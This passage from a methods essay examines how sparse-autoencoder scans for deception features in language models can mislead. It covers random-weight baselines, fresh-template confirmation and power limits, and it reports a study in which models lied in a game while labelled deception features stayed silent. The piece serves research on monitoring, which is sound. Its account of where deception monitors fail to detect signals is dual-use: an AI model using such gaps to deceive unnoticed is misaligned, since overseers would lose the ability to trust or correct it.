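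The difference affects which features a researcher would choose. Sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient, in all 28 combinations of model and task. But gradients are reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's largest activation, the gradient's prediction was often off by more than half.

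Other results are mostly similar. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) ablated, one at a time, 300 features selected partly for their correlation with correct answers, and the average change in calibration error was about a hundredth of a percentage point. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features with the highest statistical scores weren't the best ones to steer with. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) is the exception. Its researchers edited driving images, for example by turning a green light red, and the features that responded to an edit also tended to produce the expected braking when steered. Perhaps this worked because each edit changed only one thing in the scene, whereas deceptive and honest prompts ordinarily differ in more than one way.

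### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after the 2009 fMRI study, argues that researchers should also run their method on networks with random weights. Such a network has the same architecture and reads the same text, but it has learned nothing. If the method finds an equally good "deception feature" there, finding one in the trained model is little evidence of what that model has learned.

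The test works much like a permutation test. Let $T$ be the result for the trained network, such as the largest statistic in a scan, and let $T_1, \dots, T_B$ be the results for $B$ randomised copies. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099.

The paper applies this to BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained a probe on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and every probe did much better than guessing. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the random copies. A probe can do well on a random network because the network still gives each word its own vector, and some of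 that information survives the random layers. The probe can then pick up on words like "awful" even though the network is untrained.

Shuffling the labels breaks their link to the activations, so it tests whether a feature has any connection to the behaviour at all. Randomising the weights keeps the words and labels but removes what the network learned. The "cryptographic keys" feature easily passes the shuffled-label test. It might well fail the random-weight test, because a randomised GPT-2 would also have units that respond to "keys", and those units would separate the same failed prompts from the successful ones.

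A feature that fails this test can still be useful. A monitor that recognises words can work well as long as the same words appear in deployment. The test matters for claims that the model represents deception itself. But passing it isn't enough to support such a claim, because a trained network may also have learned to represent the topic or format of the prompts.

For a scan of neurons, the only extra computation is a forward pass of each randomised copy over the prompts. For a scan of features, each copy also needs its own SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a data-centre GPU, so 20 copies would take one such GPU ten days.

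SAEs trained on random networks can produce features that look meaningful. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. They had a language model describe 100 features from each SAE and predict from each description which tokens activate the feature. In the larger models, the prediction scores for trained and randomised versions were often similar. When they instead gave each occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, the scores fell to about chance, so the descriptions depended on each word keeping the same vector.

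Features in the randomised models tended to fire on one word or a few, which is easy to describe, while those in the trained models became less tied to single words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a good description score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something learned, not that SAEs fail on real models. Scans that pick features by reading their descriptions, such as those by Anthropic and by Vetter and colleagues, still need a causal test even when the descriptions are convincing. Both groups ran one.

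### Confirming finds on fresh prompts

The simplest protection against a chance finding is to test it again. A researcher can scan half of the prompts, pick 20 candidates by any method, and test only those on the other half. The Bonferroni correction for 20 tests sets the level at 0.0025 per test, so the one-sided threshold is 2.81, compared with 4.52 for all 16,384 features.

The lower threshold is valid only because the researcher chose the candidates without using the second half of the prompts. In a scan of pure noise, about 41 of 16,384 features exceed 2.81, so the top 20 would typically all pass if the researcher tested them on the same prompts used to select them. On fresh prompts, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 5%.

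Splitting a fixed set of prompts doesn't increase power. Take a feature that a single scan of all 300 prompts would detect 80% of the time. In each half, its expected statistic is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, about 3.8 instead of 5.4. It ranks in the top 20 in the first half about 78% of the time and then passes the test in the second half about 84% of the time, so it is detected about 65% of the time overall. If the researcher can write 300 new prompts instead of splitting the old ones, the same feature, once chosen, passes more than 99% of the time.

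So if chance is the only concern, it is better to run one corrected scan on all the data than to split the data into two stages. A second stage is useful because its prompts can differ in kind from the first stage's, but new random samples from the same source don't provide that difference. Each seed in the GPT-2 audit generated new prompts from the same eight objects, so about one prompt in eight still mentioned keys. Any of those samples would have "confirmed" that some keys feature predicts failure. Prompts with eight different objects would have exposed the problem.

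New templates also help with ordinary noise. Suppose each side has $T$ templates with $m$ prompts each, and two prompts from the same template have a correlation of $\rho$ in a feature's activation. If the activation has variance 1, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

$$\frac{2}{T}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

With ten templates per side, 20 prompts per template and $\rho = 0.2$, this is 0.048. Doubling the prompts per template reduces it only to 0.044, and even unlimited prompts per template can't bring it below 0.040. Spreading the same total number of prompts over twice as many templates reduces it to 0.028.

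Psychologists call this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells the thought experiment behind it. One experimenter picks some nouns and verbs, tests many people, and finds that nouns take significantly longer to process. Another picks different words and finds that verbs take significantly longer. Both results are correct for the words tested, but neither is strong evidence about nouns and verbs in general.

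The same problem is widespread in brain imaging. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, reanalysed several datasets with a model that treats the pictures or words as a sample from a larger population. In most of them, the standard test statistics had been 50% to 200% too large. In their simulations, recruiting more people made the inflation worse. With moderate variation between stimuli, the corrected effects were 17% smaller on average for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but 67% smaller for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Extra participants make the estimate for those particular stimuli very precise, and the standard analysis wrongly applies that precision to stimuli in general. Adding more prompts from an existing template leads to the same error.

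Some recent work on language models builds this into the design. Delisle and Tan wrote 32,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement and used separate templates and words for calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and final confirmation. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which searches for features that represent kinds of reasoning, fixes the chosen features and their cutoffs before the final test. It also rewrites the passages, in one set keeping the reasoning but removing the words that usually signal it. For backtracking, where a model reconsiders an earlier step, features from two ordinary token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5% of the passages in that set, while a feature from an SAE trained on averages over longer stretches of text detected 66%. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) also argues that a feature can separate reasoning from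 other text just by responding to such cue words.

### What a scan can miss

A strict threshold limits false alarms but also misses real features. Those misses are usually acceptable when a researcher is looking for candidates to study, but they are dangerous when someone takes a scan that finds nothing as evidence that a model has no feature for deception.

A null result therefore needs to come with the smallest effect that the scan would probably have detected. Take the earlier scan of 150 deceptive and 150 honest prompts, which records only whether each of 16,384 features fires. Consider the best case, a feature that never fires on honest prompts. By Fisher's exact test with a Bonferroni correction, it passes if it fires on at least 18 of the deceptive ones. The chance of that depends on how often it fires when the model is deceptive:

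| Share of deceptive prompts on which the feature fires | Chance that the scan detects it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 12% | 54% |
| 14% | 79% |
| 20% | over 99% |

The researcher could then report that the scan had about an 80% chance of detecting any given feature that fires on 14% of deceptive prompts and on no honest ones. Tarone's correction, with the 878 tests from the earlier example, would lower the 14% to about 11%. Either way, the scan would almost certainly miss a feature that fires on 5% of deceptive prompts and no honest ones, even though it would make an excellent alarm. Detecting it 80% of the time under Bonferroni would take about 450 prompts of each kind. These figures are optimistic because any firing on honest prompts makes a feature harder to detect.

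More prompts can't help if the dictionary has no feature for the behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with firing rates that varied as widely as in real models, and trained four types of SAE on them. Three types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. All four found mainly the features that fired most often. Features may be easier or harder to recover from real activations, but an SAE would be most likely to leave out features that rarely fire, such as one for a rare kind of deception.

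The signal can also be spread across too many features for any one of them to pass the threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found a direction in a small Gemma model's activations that predicts whether a prompt looks like a test, but no SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with it. Fitting a classifier to the raw activations and testing it on new templates can check for this. If the classifier separates deceptive from honest prompts but the scan finds nothing, the scan missed information that is in the activations. In the GPT-2 audit, a classifier on the raw activations (area under the ROC curve 0.929) predicted failure about as well as one on the 100 strongest features (0.927).

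Monitoring features chosen by their existing labels is even less reliable. In *The Secret Agenda* (2025), researchers had language models play a game that rewards lying and examined SAE features whose automatic descriptions mention deception. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate in most examples where the model lied. Only one of the expected features, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.
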